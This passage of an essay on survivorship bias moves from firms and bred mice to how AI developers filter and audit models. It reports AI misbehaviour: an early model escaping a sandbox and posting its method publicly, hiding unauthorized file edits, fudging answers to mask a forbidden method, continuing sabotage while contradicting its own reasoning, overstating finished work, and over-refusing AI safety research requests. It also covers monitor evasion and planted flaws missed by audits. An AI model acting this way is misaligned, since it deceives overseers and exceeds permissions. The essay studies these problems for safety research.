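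In plants that operated throughout the period, 10% more capital was associated with about 1.7% more output. Including plants that opened or closed during the period raised this to 3.0%, and the full correction raised it to about 3.4%. The increase in output associated with 10% more labour fell from about 8.5% to 6.9% and then to 6.1%. Most of the change in both estimates came from including the plants that opened or closed.

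With the corrected estimates, Olley and Pakes found that productivity in the industry grew faster after deregulation, mainly because capital moved to the more productive plants and less because individual plants improved. They could distinguish the two effects because they had repeated measurements of the same plants, as with the terns.

### Why risky practices look good among survivors

Business advice often comes from studying successful firms, and managers who imitate the firms around them also learn mainly from survivors. In 2003 Jerker Denrell argued that this makes risky practices look better than they are. A practice that raises the chance of both great success and failure will seem to improve performance if the failed firms have disappeared, even if it has no benefit on average.

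In a hypothetical group of 1,000 firms, half adopt a bold strategy that gains or loses \$30 million with equal probability, and the other half adopt a cautious one that gains or loses \$5 million, also with equal probability. Both strategies average zero. Any firm that loses more than \$20 million goes bankrupt.

| | Firms at the start | Average result, all firms | Survivors | Average result, survivors |
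|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold strategy | 500 | \$0 | 250 | +\$30 million |
| Cautious strategy | 500 | \$0 | 500 | \$0 |

Someone who studies only the 750 survivors will find that the bold strategy seems to be worth \$30 million and that all of the most profitable firms used it. If the losses were \$50 million instead of \$30 million, the strategy would cost firms \$10 million on average, but the survivors would look the same.

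The only sign of the failures is that bold firms have fallen from half of the group to a third, which an observer can notice only by knowing the original share. If new founders copy the most profitable survivors, they will all choose the bold strategy, and half of them will go bankrupt.

### From exits to motives

A full list of exits would show the bold firms' failure rate, but not why their managers took the risk. They might have wanted to maximize expected profit and misjudged the odds, or been gambling with other people's money. Exits are also an imperfect record of failure, because an owner may sell a thriving firm and a subsidy may keep a failing one open.

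Suppose records show that exactly 40% of new firms survive for ten years. Half of new firms might pursue profit and have a 50% chance of survival, compared with 30% for the rest. Or only 10% might pursue profit and have an 85% chance, compared with 35% for the rest. Both accounts fit the records, but about 62% of survivors pursue profit in the first case and about 21% in the second. Counting exits establishes the overall survival rate, but the share of new firms that pursue profit remains unknown unless someone can tell which firms had that goal.

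Researchers could ask founders about their aims at the start, before anyone knows which firms will last. Similarly, Friedman's octogenarians would be more informative if someone had interviewed their whole school class at twenty and followed them all since. But founders may not be candid, and their aims may change as the firm grows.

Behaviour can also help reveal motive, but only where different goals call for different actions. In Dutta and Radner's model, a payout-maximizing manager whose firm is almost out of money chooses the same projects as a manager who cares only about survival, so records of firms in trouble can't distinguish the two motives. When the firm is rich, the payout-maximizer pays the owners everything above a ceiling, while the manager who cares only about survival keeps it. A large cash reserve is therefore some evidence that a manager values survival over payouts, although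 the manager may just be waiting for a good investment.

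## AI models, where rejected versions are partly disclosed

AI developers could keep better records of failure than any bankruptcy court, because they can save every version of a model with its training data and test results and count their failed attempts exactly. But outsiders depend on what developers choose to publish.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is a well-documented example. Anthropic announced it in April 2026 but offered it only to selected partners, largely because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the model's abilities and behaviour, and its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assesses whether the model might cause serious harm by acting against Anthropic's wishes.

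### The filters before release

| Step | What drops out | What Anthropic published about Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Repair of training tasks | Tasks that reward cheating | That it fixed "numerous" faults and missed some |
| Monitoring during training | Flagged training examples, and the faults behind them | The share of known cheats that the monitor caught in a test |
| Choice among versions | Earlier snapshots of the model | Test results, mostly for the final snapshot |
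| Audits and trial use inside the company | Versions that behave badly | Descriptions of the worst incidents and a rough total |
| Retraining | The behaviour that prompted it | The kinds of training task added |
| Release | Uses that Anthropic considers too risky | Its reasons for limiting access |

Before training begins, Anthropic checks the tasks for ways to earn a high score without doing the work. It has not measured how well this check works. A separate check for tasks in which gaining power or resources would help the model score highly found nothing concerning.

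During reinforcement learning, an automated monitor reads the model's attempts. Anthropic tested a key part of this monitor on realistic examples of cheating, and it flagged about 90% of them often enough to raise a serious alarm. The test directly measures sensitivity to cheating, but not to misaligned goals. The monitor sometimes missed a model that did only the part of a task that would affect its score. It also missed one that stated a wrong answer so confidently that an AI grader accepted it.

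Anthropic then had Mythos Preview rewrite examples that the monitor had reliably caught. None fell below the alarm threshold when the model had one attempt at each, but about 40% did when it had up to 50 attempts and could see the monitor's reasoning between rounds. Anthropic considers the 50-attempt condition unrealistically harsh because it does not train models against this monitor. The result still gives some idea of how much sensitivity a fixed test can lose when something optimizes against it.

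### Audit, rewind and retrain

Anthropic's 2025 essay *Putting up Bumpers* describes what developers might do when an audit finds a problem. Developers audit a model at several points in its later training, using many methods in parallel. If they see signs of misalignment, they look for the cause, rewind the training as far as necessary, change it and try again. They stop when a model shows no more warning signs, or change plans if the attempts keep failing in the same way. They keep monitoring the model after release, and restart the loop if they see a serious warning.

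The plan depends on the loop ending after fairly few rounds and on the model that passes being very likely to be aligned. According to the essay, both are uncertain and will probably become less reliable for systems that reason much better than people do.

Each round also selects slightly for models that evade the audits, so a model that passes only after many rounds may be one that evades them. By the essay's estimate, a developer with excellent versions of all the methods it lists could plausibly run the loop thousands of times without much harm, while one with only two or three methods might, with bad luck, fail within a handful of rounds.

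A calculation with invented numbers shows how the two estimates can be so far apart. Suppose each method misses 20% of misaligned models, independently of the others. Two methods together miss 4%, so there is an 18% chance that at least one of five misaligned attempts gets through. Six methods together miss about 1 in 16,000, so the chance is only 6% even after 1,000 misaligned attempts. But if 1% of misaligned models can evade all six methods, the chance reaches 63% after 100 misaligned attempts. The number of methods therefore matters less than whether they share a weakness. The calculation leaves out what developers learn between rounds.

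As evidence that audits can work, the essay points out that there are essentially no known natural cases of misalignment that thorough testing clearly could not have caught. But this evidence is also filtered, because developers learn of a misaligned model only if a test or later use exposes it. The known cases would therefore look catchable even if there were others that testing could not catch. Wide use after release helps reveal misalignment, because users put models in situations that no auditor thought of, but it would not necessarily expose a schemer waiting for a better opportunity.

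### What earlier versions of Mythos Preview did

Anthropic spent 24 hours reviewing the alignment of an early version of Mythos Preview before letting staff use it widely, which it had not done for any previous model. The version passed, and internal use began on 24 February 2026. Anthropic later observed a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving versions older than the one it released.

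In one test, a simulated user told the model to escape from a secured computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. It did so, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. In another case, an early version obtained the answer to an estimation question by a forbidden method, then worked out an answer independently, reasoning that its submission should not be too accurate. In a third case, the model found a way to edit files without permission and kept its edits out of the change history. Such concealment occurred in fewer than 0.001% of interactions during internal testing.

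Anthropic is fairly confident that these versions were trying to complete the user's task by unacceptable means and had no hidden goal. In tests that isolate a model's inclinations, they seemed safer than Claude Opus 4.6, the company's previous leading model. They still posed more risk, because they were more capable and staff gave them more freedom.

Anthropic responded by adding training tasks that tempt a model to exceed its permissions, destroy things or do more than the user asked, and penalize it if it does. Some of these tasks begin after the misbehaviour has happened, to teach the model to admit it and avoid making things worse. Anthropic describes the final version as greatly improved, though it still takes reckless shortcuts when little is at stake.

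Anthropic also found no clear cover-ups by the final version. This is weaker evidence of improvement than it seems, because monitoring of coding sessions had already found fewer than one clear cover-up per million. If the final version still covered something up once per million sessions on average, there would be a 37% chance of seeing no cases in a million sessions.

Anthropic's automated audits struggled to imitate long sessions on networked computers, where the incidents occurred, and Anthropic acknowledges that it did not know how risky the early versions were when it first deployed them. Trial use revealed problems that the review had missed. If Anthropic had stopped at the review, the early version would have counted as a success.

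To estimate the base rate, we would also need to know how many versions there were. Anthropic repeatedly mentions earlier versions in its account of the release process and its summary of the alignment findings, but does not say how many there were. Even a count would need explanation, because Anthropic takes snapshots of a model at various points in training. A version would count as a failure if Anthropic abandoned it and restarted from an earlier point. If training continued from a snapshot, that snapshot was an unfinished attempt, and counting it as a failure would make the process look worse than it is.

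### Keeping the audits informative

Anthropic's risk update uses "Goodharting" to mean that a model learns to do well on an evaluation in a narrow way, so that the result no longer reflects its behaviour elsewhere. The term comes from Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Goodharting can happen when developers train a model against an evaluation or repeatedly retrain it to improve the evaluation result.

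Anthropic tries to avoid this by using separate situations for finding problems, comparing remedies and training the model. It does not train on its broad audits and monitoring. When these expose a problem, staff build a small, fixed evaluation that reproduces it and use that to compare remedies. The training data for the remedy comes from a third set of situations. If the problem also disappears from the broad audits, the model has probably learned something general.

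For example, Anthropic found that its models refused too many requests for help with AI safety research. Staff traced this to an imbalance in other training data, which had taught the models to refuse requests written in a certain style. They corrected the imbalance without training on any safety research requests. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic added tasks that rewarded the model only for avoiding the bad behaviour, not for completing the work, because of concern that it might otherwise learn to misbehave more discreetly.

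Anthropic concluded that the risk of Goodharting was low, but it also disclosed that in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, the program that calculated the reward could accidentally see the model's written reasoning. Anthropic tries not to train on this reasoning, because a model under pressure to make its reasoning look good might stop revealing what auditors need to know. The same error occurred with Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic is unsure how much it affected Mythos Preview.

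Even without accidents, the audits influence training indirectly through repeated rounds of retraining. Anthropic's public discussion of Goodharting does not give the number of rounds, and Anthropic has removed some of the surrounding text as proprietary.

### Private variants on a public leaderboard

In one case, outsiders counted versions that companies had not announced, although it concerns performance, not goals. On the website Chatbot Arena, users type a request, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a score for each AI model. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies were testing many private variants at once and could publish only the best one's score.

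Singh and colleagues collected 5,864 contests between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models which company had trained them. They identified 27 private variants from Meta, all tested shortly before the Llama 4 release, and 10 from Google. They could not see the variants' scores, so they used a simulation to estimate how much a company might gain by choosing its best variant.

For this simulation, the paper's summary gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from twenty. As with the optimizer's curse, the gain depends on how much the scores vary. If the scores follow a bell curve, the first result implies a standard deviation of about 65 points, and the second about 27.

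LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objected to the simulation for a related reason. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, it argued that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily, so the simulated gain had nothing to do with the real leaderboard. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking toward zero as new votes arrive. It added that any substantial gain must come from a better model. If variants differ in quality, a company that picks the best one serves its users well, as with the net that catches only large fish. But the winning score still includes some luck until new votes correct it.

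Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of a model to the real leaderboard. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. LMArena correctly replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise, but a company that publishes the higher of two scores benefits from this noise. If the margins of about 21 points are 95% intervals, the higher score of two identical copies will be about 6 points too high on average.

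Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Several members of the research team worked for Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product. LMArena maintained that any company could test private variants under a policy that had been public since March 2024. Nevertheless, if a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel, LMArena planned to mark the released model's score as provisional until it had received 2,000 new votes after release. Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish every variant's score permanently, which would show readers how many variants had been tested.

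Chatbot Arena scores measure how much people like a model's answers, not what the model pursues, and nothing suggests that Meta's unreleased variants had worse goals than the released one. Singh and colleagues could count those variants only because the variants appeared on a public website under invented names. A version that fails an alignment audit may never leave the company, in which case outsiders could not count it.

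### Different motives behind the same behaviour

Even a full list of rejected versions would mainly record how they behaved, and score-seekers, schemers and models with a patchwork of habits can all behave well in training. The behavioral selection model, which Mallen and Shlegeris proposed in December 2025, explains this by tracing how a model's actions affect its score, and how the score affects what the model does after release. A motive persists if it favours actions that keep it influential along this causal chain. A score-seeker aims for a high score, which is a cause of its selection, while a schemer aims for a consequence of being selected, such as power after release.

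Other factors also affect which motive a model ends up with. Training may favour motives that take little of the network to represent, which could help both score-seeking and scheming. Many possible long-term goals would lead to scheming, so training is more likely to find one of them. But a schemer has to work out why good behaviour serves its goal, and training may favour models that skip this step. Models also keep much of what they learned from human writing. Many current models probably finish training without trying some of the cheats that would have raised their scores, so selection has shaped them less than it could have.

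An audit can increase the share of schemers among the models that pass it. Suppose that 50% of candidates have the intended motive, 30% want only a high score and 20% are schemers. An audit offers a high score for doing harm. It passes 90% of the candidates with the intended motive, 10% of the score-seekers and 90% of the schemers. The share with the intended motive rises to 68% of the survivors, but the share of schemers also rises, to 27%.

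### Tests by the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested some models before their release. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models act as research assistants at a simulated AI company, with opportunities to sabotage safety research. The models were Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. An automated grader flagged some sessions, but people reviewed a sample of these and found only false alarms. Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help, and did so openly.

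UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes a larger round of testing, with 297 scenarios. It covered pre-release versions of Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, along with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The institute again found no model that began sabotaging research unprompted. It then started the models partway through tasks, after the assistant had already begun a sabotage attempt in the preceding history. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, compared with 4% for Sonnet 4.6, 3% for Opus 4.6 and 0% for Opus 4.7.

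When the history included reasoning about sabotage and Mythos Preview continued it, the model's own reasoning contradicted what it told the user in 65% of cases, compared with 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The institute does not know why. In its risk update, Anthropic describes what seems to be the same finding and attributes it to an early version of Mythos Preview, so the version that partners received may behave differently.

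Anthropic had already trained and monitored the models in these tests, so they were survivors or close to it. The tests therefore can't show how often its training produces a saboteur. We learn more about the survivors from these tests than from another run of Anthropic's own audits, to the extent that the tests and audits fail in different cases. The two overlap somewhat, because the institute built its simulations on Petri, an auditing tool that Anthropic also uses. All the models in the larger round could reliably distinguish the scenarios from real use when the institute asked them to. Souly and colleagues add that a model might commit sabotage only when it is very confident of escaping detection.

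### What well-behaved models show about training

In late 2025, some alignment researchers began to argue publicly that existing methods more or less succeed by default. They said models kept getting better at doing what their developers wanted, contrary to older arguments that stronger optimization would make models pursue faulty measures at people's expense. They also said that models cheated less than expected and seemed to cheat less with each release, and that the models' written reasoning mostly seemed honest and had not revealed plans to take over the world.

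Improvement from one released model to the next could come from better training or stricter screening, and users can't tell which. A model's written reasoning could be better evidence about training if developers neither train on it nor reject models because of it. But auditors do read it, so it may influence which models are rejected, and Anthropic's accident shows that it can also affect the reward.

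The optimists do attribute the good behaviour to the training process. They think models learn a detailed picture of good and bad conduct from human writing, and that modest further training is enough to make them favour the good. If so, the base rate should be high. Anthropic offers some support that doesn't depend on released models. When its researchers tried to produce misaligned models, small changes to its normal training did not readily lead to coherent or subtle misalignment. However, those experiments used models much less capable than Mythos Preview.

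Others doubt that even the survivors are well aligned. Critics of the optimistic argument pointed out that Claude Opus 4.5 cheated on 35% of a set of impossible programming tasks, despite instructions to report such problems. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt reports that Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 often exaggerated what they had done, failed to mention problems and stopped early while claiming to have finished. On very hard tasks, they quite commonly cheated without making it clear. Greenblatt doubts that a coherent hidden goal explains this, and mostly blames training that rewards work for looking good when graders can't easily check it.

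Greenblatt acknowledges that he gives models harder and less closely supervised tasks than most people do, so typical users probably see less of this. His experience is useful partly because it is unusual, since it shows how survivors behave in situations the developer's tests may not have covered. He thinks Anthropic's descriptions of these models were too favourable partly because the company had overfitted to its own measurements and its internal use of them.

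Greenblatt also argues that companies keep the training methods whose models behave well in use, which favours models that exploit faulty scoring during training but don't visibly do so afterwards. Schemers fit that description, though other models do too. He gave a 70% chance that the problems he saw would be much reduced within a year, but expected similar ones to persist on work that even experts find hard to judge. Better behaviour on easily checked tasks would therefore not show that the problems had been solved.

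Later evidence suggests that the earlier system cards described only milder forms of some problems. After investigating a set of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic reported that Claude tended to dismiss evidence that it was on the real internet and was willing to do harm to complete a task. Anthropic judged these cases more serious than any similar behavior in its previous system cards. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" instead of "very low" when it released Claude Fable 5.1, citing its greater uncertainty after such incidents.

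In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger largely agrees with the optimists that most current language models are pretty well aligned, but disagrees about what this implies. He argues that developers have so far faced only the easier forms of the problem. People can still check what models do. The misaligned behaviour that developers have found was easy to recognize, often because it showed in the model's written reasoning, but more capable models may hide such behaviour better.

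Hubinger worries most about training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company, where gaining resources and influence would raise a model's score. At the beginning of 2024, he put the chance that this would cause a catastrophic problem at 20% to 25%. He put the chance of catastrophic misalignment from learning to predict text alone at 5% to 10%, and has since lowered it to between 1% and 5%. He has not become similarly reassured about long tasks, because developers had done little training of that kind when he wrote. If he is right, even an exact base rate for past models would be a poor guide to models trained this way.

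## Experiments in which every failure is counted

An experimenter who keeps every line of animals, or every training run, doesn't have to guess how many failures have disappeared. But these experiments are less realistic. Laboratory animals live in cages, the AI models that researchers can afford to train many times are small, and models with a known flaw usually have it because someone put it there deliberately.

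### Breeding mice to run

Animal breeders separate what selection sorts from what it passes on with the breeder's equation:

$$R=h^2S$$

Here $S$ is the difference between the chosen parents' average and the average of the whole generation they came from. $R$ is the difference between their offspring's average and the average of that same parental generation. The heritability, $h^2$, is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences parents reliably pass on.

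Suppose the mice in one generation turn a running wheel 5,000 times a day on average, and a breeder chooses parents that average 7,000. Then $S$ is 2,000. If the offspring average 5,400, $R$ is 400 and the heritability is 0.2. The other 1,600 turns of the parents' advantage came from things they didn't pass on, such as a good week. $S$ measures only the breeder's sorting, so it would be 2,000 even if running were not heritable at all. The offspring would then average 5,000 again, and the breeder would have to start over with each generation.

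In the 1990s the biologist Theodore Garland and his colleagues began breeding house mice for voluntary running. They started with 224 mice from a genetically varied laboratory strain and divided the descendants into eight lines, with about ten breeding pairs in each. Every generation, young mice had access to a wheel for six days. In four lines, the researchers bred from the male and female that ran most in each family on the last two days. In the other four, they chose parents without regard to running.

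The unselected lines show how much running would have changed anyway, for instance because of a new diet. Using four lines of each kind helps rule out luck, since a trait can drift far by chance in a line with only ten pairs. Because the researchers followed all eight lines, a selected line that failed to respond would have stayed in the results.

After ten generations, the selected lines ran about 75% more than the unselected ones. The heritability calculated from the response ranged from 0.12 to 0.24 across the four selected lines. The gap eventually grew to roughly threefold, then stopped growing somewhere between about the fifteenth and the thirtieth generation. Vincent Careau and colleagues analysed 31 generations and nearly 18,000 mice, and found that the timing and height of this plateau differed between the sexes and among the four lines. The researchers were still choosing parents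 that ran more than their generation's average, so $S$ remained large, but the offspring no longer improved and $R$ fell to about zero. Genetic variation had shrunk in the selected lines, but not enough to explain the plateau.

All four attempts to increase running succeeded, which is good evidence that such breeding doesn't usually fail. Counting every failure removes survivorship bias, but sampling error remains, and four attempts is a small sample. All four would succeed 6% of the time if the true success rate were 50%, and 41% of the time if it were 80%.

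### What the mice came to want

A mouse could run farther because it has a better body for running or because it wants to run more. Garland's group found changes of both kinds. To look for a change in motivation, Justin Rhodes and colleagues let mice run for six days and then blocked some of the wheels on the seventh. Among mice that could not run, those from the selected lines showed more activity in several brain regions, including some involved in reward. Running at that moment can't explain the difference, but the selected mice had also run more on the previous days, which could have contributed.

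Terry Belke and Garland tried a more direct test, in which mice pressed a lever to earn time on a wheel. When each reward was 90 seconds of running, almost all the unselected mice finished a session of 20 rewards, but few of the selected mice did. When each reward was 30 minutes, nearly all the mice in both groups finished. Belke and Garland suggested that selection had made short runs less rewarding.

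This closely matches the criterion, since the researchers selected for total running over whole days. It is further from what someone might assume on hearing that the mice were bred to love running. Anyone who used these mice in an experiment with 90-second rewards would have found them less motivated than ordinary mice.

The lines also evolved similar behaviour in different ways. In two of the four selected lines, a gene variant that roughly halves the muscle mass of the hind legs became common. Counting the lines that run far therefore gives the success rate for running, but finding out how many have a particular motive would require the lever test, or something like it, in every line.

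### Breeding as a comparison for AI training

Some participants in the alignment debate argued in 2026 that AI training resembles selective breeding more than natural selection. A breeder decides what conditions the animals face and which traits to reward, much as a developer chooses the training text, tasks and scoring. Dogs are an encouraging example because people bred them for life with humans, and most breeds rarely attack anyone unprovoked. The exceptions are mostly breeds that people selected for aggression.

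On this argument, AI developers have some advantages over breeders. A breeder must wait for useful variation to appear, whereas gradient training calculates how to adjust each weight. Dog genes contain nothing like a concept of what an owner wants, but a language model can describe human wishes in detail. Proponents accept that a model may understand those wishes without acting on them. They also accept that a far more intelligent dog might be dangerous, because it could try to replace its owners with people who loved dogs even more.

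Today's dogs, however, come from the lineages that people kept. For thousands of years people have killed, driven off or declined to breed from dogs that bit them, and nobody recorded how many lineages they abandoned. Friendly dogs show that breeding can produce friendliness, but they are weak evidence of how often it does. The mouse experiment is better evidence of how often breeding succeeds, although it concerns a much simpler trait.

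Breeders can also calculate how strongly they are selecting for a trait, which is harder when nobody set out to reward the trait. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. Apollo says it has verified the framework on several training set-ups. If it works for misaligned traits in large models, developers could trace such a trait to the pressure that favoured it instead of only discarding the models that have it.

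### One recipe, many seeds

The closest counterpart to replicated lines is a training run repeated with different random seeds. A seed is a number that fixes the random parts of training, such as the order of the training examples. If developers ran the same training procedure with a hundred seeds and kept every result, they could count how many models turned out as intended.

In 2020, Thomas McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence implies another, and reported results for all of them. Every copy started from the same pretrained weights. On new examples of the usual kind, the copies' accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%. On pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second, it ranged from 0% to 66%.

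Some copies had evidently learned to rely on shared words, which usually works on ordinary examples, while others had learned more about word order. A developer who checked only ordinary accuracy before releasing one copy could have released any of them. A team led by Alexander D'Amour at Google reported a similar pattern in other systems, including medical ones. Models that differed only in their random seeds performed equally well on the standard test but differently under new conditions.

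These experiments measured skill, but chance may also help determine which of several equally high-scoring motives a model acquires. A developer who has trained a model once and found it well behaved has seen one sample of what that training could produce. BERT is tiny by current standards, so its results don't show how much the goals of large models vary between training runs. Larger models might vary more than BERT or less.

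The experiment is hard to repeat for alignment because a leading model costs too much to train a hundred times. Developers could repeat only the later stages, as McCoy and colleagues did, but all the copies would then share whatever they had learned in the first stage. If that stage made scheming likely, it would do so in every copy, so a hundred copies would amount to much less than a hundred independent attempts.

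The other obstacle is that nobody has an answer key for what a model wants. McCoy and colleagues had one for their test, since they knew that "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor." When a model writes a program with a security hole, its intent is clear if its reasoning announces a plan to exploit the hole. Without such a statement, the program looks the same whether the hole was sabotage or a mistake.

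### Planting a flaw and looking for it

Researchers can give a model a flaw on purpose. They call the result a model organism, by analogy with the mice and flies that biologists study. Because the researchers know which models have the flaw, they can count how many a test catches and how many it misses. When the people looking for the flaw don't know what it is, researchers often call the exercise an auditing game.

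These exercises measure the test, not the training process. If auditors find nine out of ten planted flaws, the test's sensitivity to flaws of that kind is about 90%, but the exercise doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such a flaw.

In its risk update for Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes several attempts to test its auditing methods in this way.

| Models with a known flaw | Who searched | Result |
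|---|---|---|
| A version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, trained to be subtly misaligned | People, using some of the methods later applied to Mythos Preview | They found the behaviour and its cause |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with instructions to show one of ten odd behaviours | An automated audit with no human help | It identified 7 of the 10 |
| Four versions of Claude Sonnet 4, from realistic variants of Anthropic's normal training | An automated audit, then a brief human review | The audit rated all four worse than their unmodified counterparts, and the review found serious deception in each |
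| Three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, trained to undermine Anthropic but not to hide it | One person with an automated auditing agent | They found all three and flagged neither of two harmless models |
| A model that sabotages code only after repeated use with the same memory file | Anthropic's alignment audit | It missed the flaw |

In the most recent exercise, the model could save notes in an external file and read them in later sessions. It introduced bugs into code only after several sessions with the same file, so an auditor who started afresh each time would see nothing wrong. Anthropic chose this behaviour because it would be hard to find, but did not train the model to conceal it or to avoid mentioning it in unfamiliar situations.

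Anthropic regards the miss as consistent with its existing view that an audit may overlook behaviour that rarely or never occurs in the situations the audit and internal trials cover. It adds that its monitoring of models in use does detect the sabotage, and that its training monitor flags the data used to create the flaw. If Mythos Preview had the same flaw, the flaw would cause no harm under Anthropic's current pattern of use, but it could if staff adopted a new tool that triggered the behaviour.

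This is a reasonable defence of the safeguards as a whole, but the audit would still have passed this model for release. Protection would then have depended on the monitor catching the sabotage once the model was in use.

The successes also need caution because the samples are small. An auditor with a 50% chance of finding each saboteur would find all three 12.5% of the time. An auditor who wrongly flagged half of all harmless models would clear both harmless models 25% of the time. In the Sonnet 4 exercise, the human review also found concerning behaviour, though less of it, in all four unmodified models, which Anthropic attributes to the way it had trained them. The exercise therefore compared worse models with better ones and does not give a clean false-alarm rate.

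Pooling the rows into one detection rate would not help much, because the rate depends on the mix of planted flaws. Suppose an audit catches 95% of open saboteurs and 10% of models whose flaw depends on a memory file. Its measured sensitivity would be 86.5% if nine-tenths of the tested models were open saboteurs, and 27% if only a fifth were. Any estimate of alignment that uses a measured sensitivity therefore depends on which flaws the experimenters chose to plant.

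### How much the audits can establish

Anthropic used its audit to support the conclusion, as quoted by Redwood Research, that Mythos Preview "does not possess any unknown propensities that would increase alignment risk." Part of the argument is that a coherently misaligned model, meaning one that acts as a single agent with the same bad aims in most situations, would probably have been caught.

Whether a model can hide misalignment from an audit depends on how well it can keep a secret. Anthropic tested this by giving Mythos Preview secret information and looking for leaks, and by setting it hidden side tasks. The model sometimes completed a side task undetected even while reasoning at length in writing, which no earlier Anthropic model had managed, but its success rate was low. Anthropic was "moderately confident" that the model could not have hidden coherent misalignment from the audit,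 though the tests did not closely match the situations of interest and the model might have underperformed deliberately. The tests also put the secret in the model's instructions, which may make it harder to keep than a goal acquired in training.

Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI models safely even if they are misaligned, criticized the assessment in 2026 as weak evidence. This criticism is compatible with thinking that Mythos Preview was safe to release. Redwood already considered models at that level unlikely to cause a catastrophe, so little depended on the assessment. But confidence that comes mostly from such prior beliefs will not carry over to a more capable model for which they no longer hold.

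Redwood Research's *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence* argues more generally against relying on searches for situations in which a model misbehaves. It recommends that a responsible developer in a hurry put three times as much effort into other methods of control as into such searches. But it also describes a use for them in research on model organisms, for example when researchers have built a model that schemes and tries to avoid detection.

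In *Claude Mythos*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz took the missed model organism as confirmation that a misaligned model could pass all of Anthropic's evaluations with fairly simple strategies. He was still confident that Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview correctly, because he thought a model would have to be considerably smarter to arrive at such a strategy during training without anyone noticing. The exercise shows that the audit can miss a misaligned model, but not how likely ordinary training is to produce one that it would miss.

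### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

A monitor can look for the training examples that teach a planted flaw, but natural flaws may not come from such examples. Anthropic lists several routes to misalignment, and some of them leave nothing suspicious in the later stages of training. A model might keep a bad habit from the text it first learned to predict, which Anthropic thinks is why Claude models have resorted to blackmail in some tests. Or each training example might be harmless but the collection unbalanced, so that the model learns the wrong general lesson. The monitor flagged the data behind the memory-file saboteur, but that is little evidence that it would catch flaws with these other origins.

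Training also filters natural flaws in a way that it doesn't filter most planted ones. It penalizes visible misbehaviour, so a coherently misaligned model that reaches the audit has probably already learned to behave well where its overseers are looking. By Anthropic's account, the Haiku model is the only one in its major exercises that researchers extensively optimized to make the flaw hard to discover. It is encouraging that auditors found that flaw, but the model was much weaker than Mythos Preview. The open saboteurs were probably easier to catch than a real saboteur that had survived training would be, so a sensitivity measured on them is likely to be too high for the models that matter most.

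The argument partly reverses for flaws that appear only in narrow circumstances. If nothing in training triggered a flaw, the model can't have learned in training to conceal it, so the flaw may be obvious once it appears. But it is hard to trigger. If one situation in 10,000 sets it off, an audit of 2,000 randomly chosen situations has only an 18% chance of including one. The memory-file model's flaw is fairly similar to this kind, and the audit missed it.

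Real models may also recognize that they are being tested. Anthropic tried to measure how this affects behavior by suppressing the internal patterns that represent awareness of being evaluated in Mythos Preview. The model then became somewhat more willing to follow harmful instructions, while deception and power-seeking changed little. But Anthropic had no direct evidence that this method would expose a model that misbehaved only when it believed a situation was real. Researchers could check by deliberately giving a model that flaw and seeing whether the method reveals it.

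To make planted flaws more realistic, researchers copy the natural flaws they know about, so a collection of model organisms built from past incidents will over-represent misbehaviour that is easy to see. The four Sonnet 4 models partly avoid this because their misalignment came out of something close to normal training. Generating flaws with many different training methods, including some whose results researchers can't predict, would further reduce the dependence on past discoveries.

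### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

Accidents can supply more natural evidence than a planted flaw. In October 2026, Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts, which researchers often call reward hacking, had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well as to its work. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) presented the accident as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

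Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that did not contribute to any released model. Over the course of training, language about hacking in the model's reasoning became 61% less frequent, while features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

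Suppose hacking rose in step with those features. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 were silent and 89 open. By the end there were 126, about 46 of them silent and 80 open. Silent shortcuts had roughly quadrupled, while open ones had fallen by only about 10%. An observer who counted hacking-related words would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half.

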